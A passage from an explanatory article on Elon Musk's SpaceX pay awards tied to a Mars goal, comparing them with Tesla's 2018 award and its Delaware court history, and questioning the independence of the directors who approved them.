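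The awards are a poor explanation for Musk's optimism in general. He founded SpaceX in 2002 with the goal of one day colonising Mars (Axios, *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out*, 2026), and he was missing his own deadlines long before 2026. The board more likely built his pay around ambitions he already had. The price incentive from his ordinary shares remains a possible explanation, because he also owned large stakes in SpaceX and Tesla when he made the earlier forecasts.

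The Mars award may itself have worked as publicity. Fortune China (2026) suggested that it was partly meant to build excitement for the listing, and said the whole prospectus read like marketing. The award lets SpaceX show ambition at no cost unless the Mars condition is met. But it is nearly worthless to Musk if the condition is not met, so it is also consistent with him believing in the goal.

### Tesla's 2018 award and the court case

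SpaceX's awards resemble one that Tesla gave Musk in 2018. The 2018 award offered him options on 1 percent of Tesla's shares at each of 12 steps, and each step required Tesla to reach both a market value and an operating result. Tesla was then worth less than $60 billion, and the required market values ran from $100 billion to $650 billion. Tesla had met every target by early 2023, according to *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk’s 2018 Pay Package* (Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues, 2025).

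The operating targets in Musk's Tesla award were for revenue and earnings, which a car company could reach within a few years. Optimistic statements could therefore help release shares much sooner than under the Mars award, although Tesla still had to sell enough cars to meet the targets.

A shareholder sued over Musk's Tesla award, initially valued at around $56 billion, claiming that he had controlled the company and unduly influenced the board's decision to grant it. In 2024, the Delaware Court of Chancery agreed that he was a controlling shareholder, so he had to prove that the award was entirely fair to Tesla. He failed, and the court cancelled the award (Morris James, 2026).

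The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the cancellation on 19 December 2025. Musk had worked under the award for six years, and the justices thought it unfair to leave him unpaid for that work. They restored the award in full and gave the shareholder $1 in damages, according to Bell, Kristy and Grasso's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Rescission*. Katten's *Delaware Corporate Law at an Inflection Point* reported that the award was worth more than $100 billion by then.

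The Delaware Supreme Court let Musk keep the options without declaring the award fair. It ruled only that cancellation was the wrong remedy, according to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk’s Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025). The justices disagreed about whether Musk had done anything wrong and left that question open.

Defenders of the award can cite Tesla's strong record. Tesla's value had to rise more than tenfold for Musk to receive the full award, and he would have received nothing from it if the value had stayed flat. Shareholders who held their stock from 2018 became much richer alongside him. But Musk already owned more than a fifth of Tesla, so a tenfold rise would have made him tens of billions of dollars without any new options. Nobody can therefore tell how much of Tesla's growth the award caused.

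Critics are more concerned with who agreed to the award. Hard targets do not show that a board bargained well, since independent directors might have secured the same work for less pay. Two of SpaceX's eight directors, Antonio Gracias and Steve Jurvetson, were on Tesla's board in 2018. Ira Ehrenpreis, a current Tesla director, was due to chair the SpaceX committee that sets executive pay.

Gracias was due to join that committee too, although SpaceX does not count him as independent. His investment firm leases computing equipment to xAI under contracts worth about $20 billion. Stock exchanges normally require every member of a pay committee to be an independent director, but they exempt companies that one person controls.

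SpaceX considers five of its eight directors independent. Several of them run investment firms, and any that still own SpaceX shares lose money if the company overpays Musk. That gives them some reason to bargain with him, though less reason to discourage a forecast that raises the share price.

Investors who bought shares in the June listing had no say over the awards, which the board had already made. The outcome of a legal challenge would be harder to predict than in the Tesla case, because SpaceX is a Texas company and Texas law governs both award contracts.
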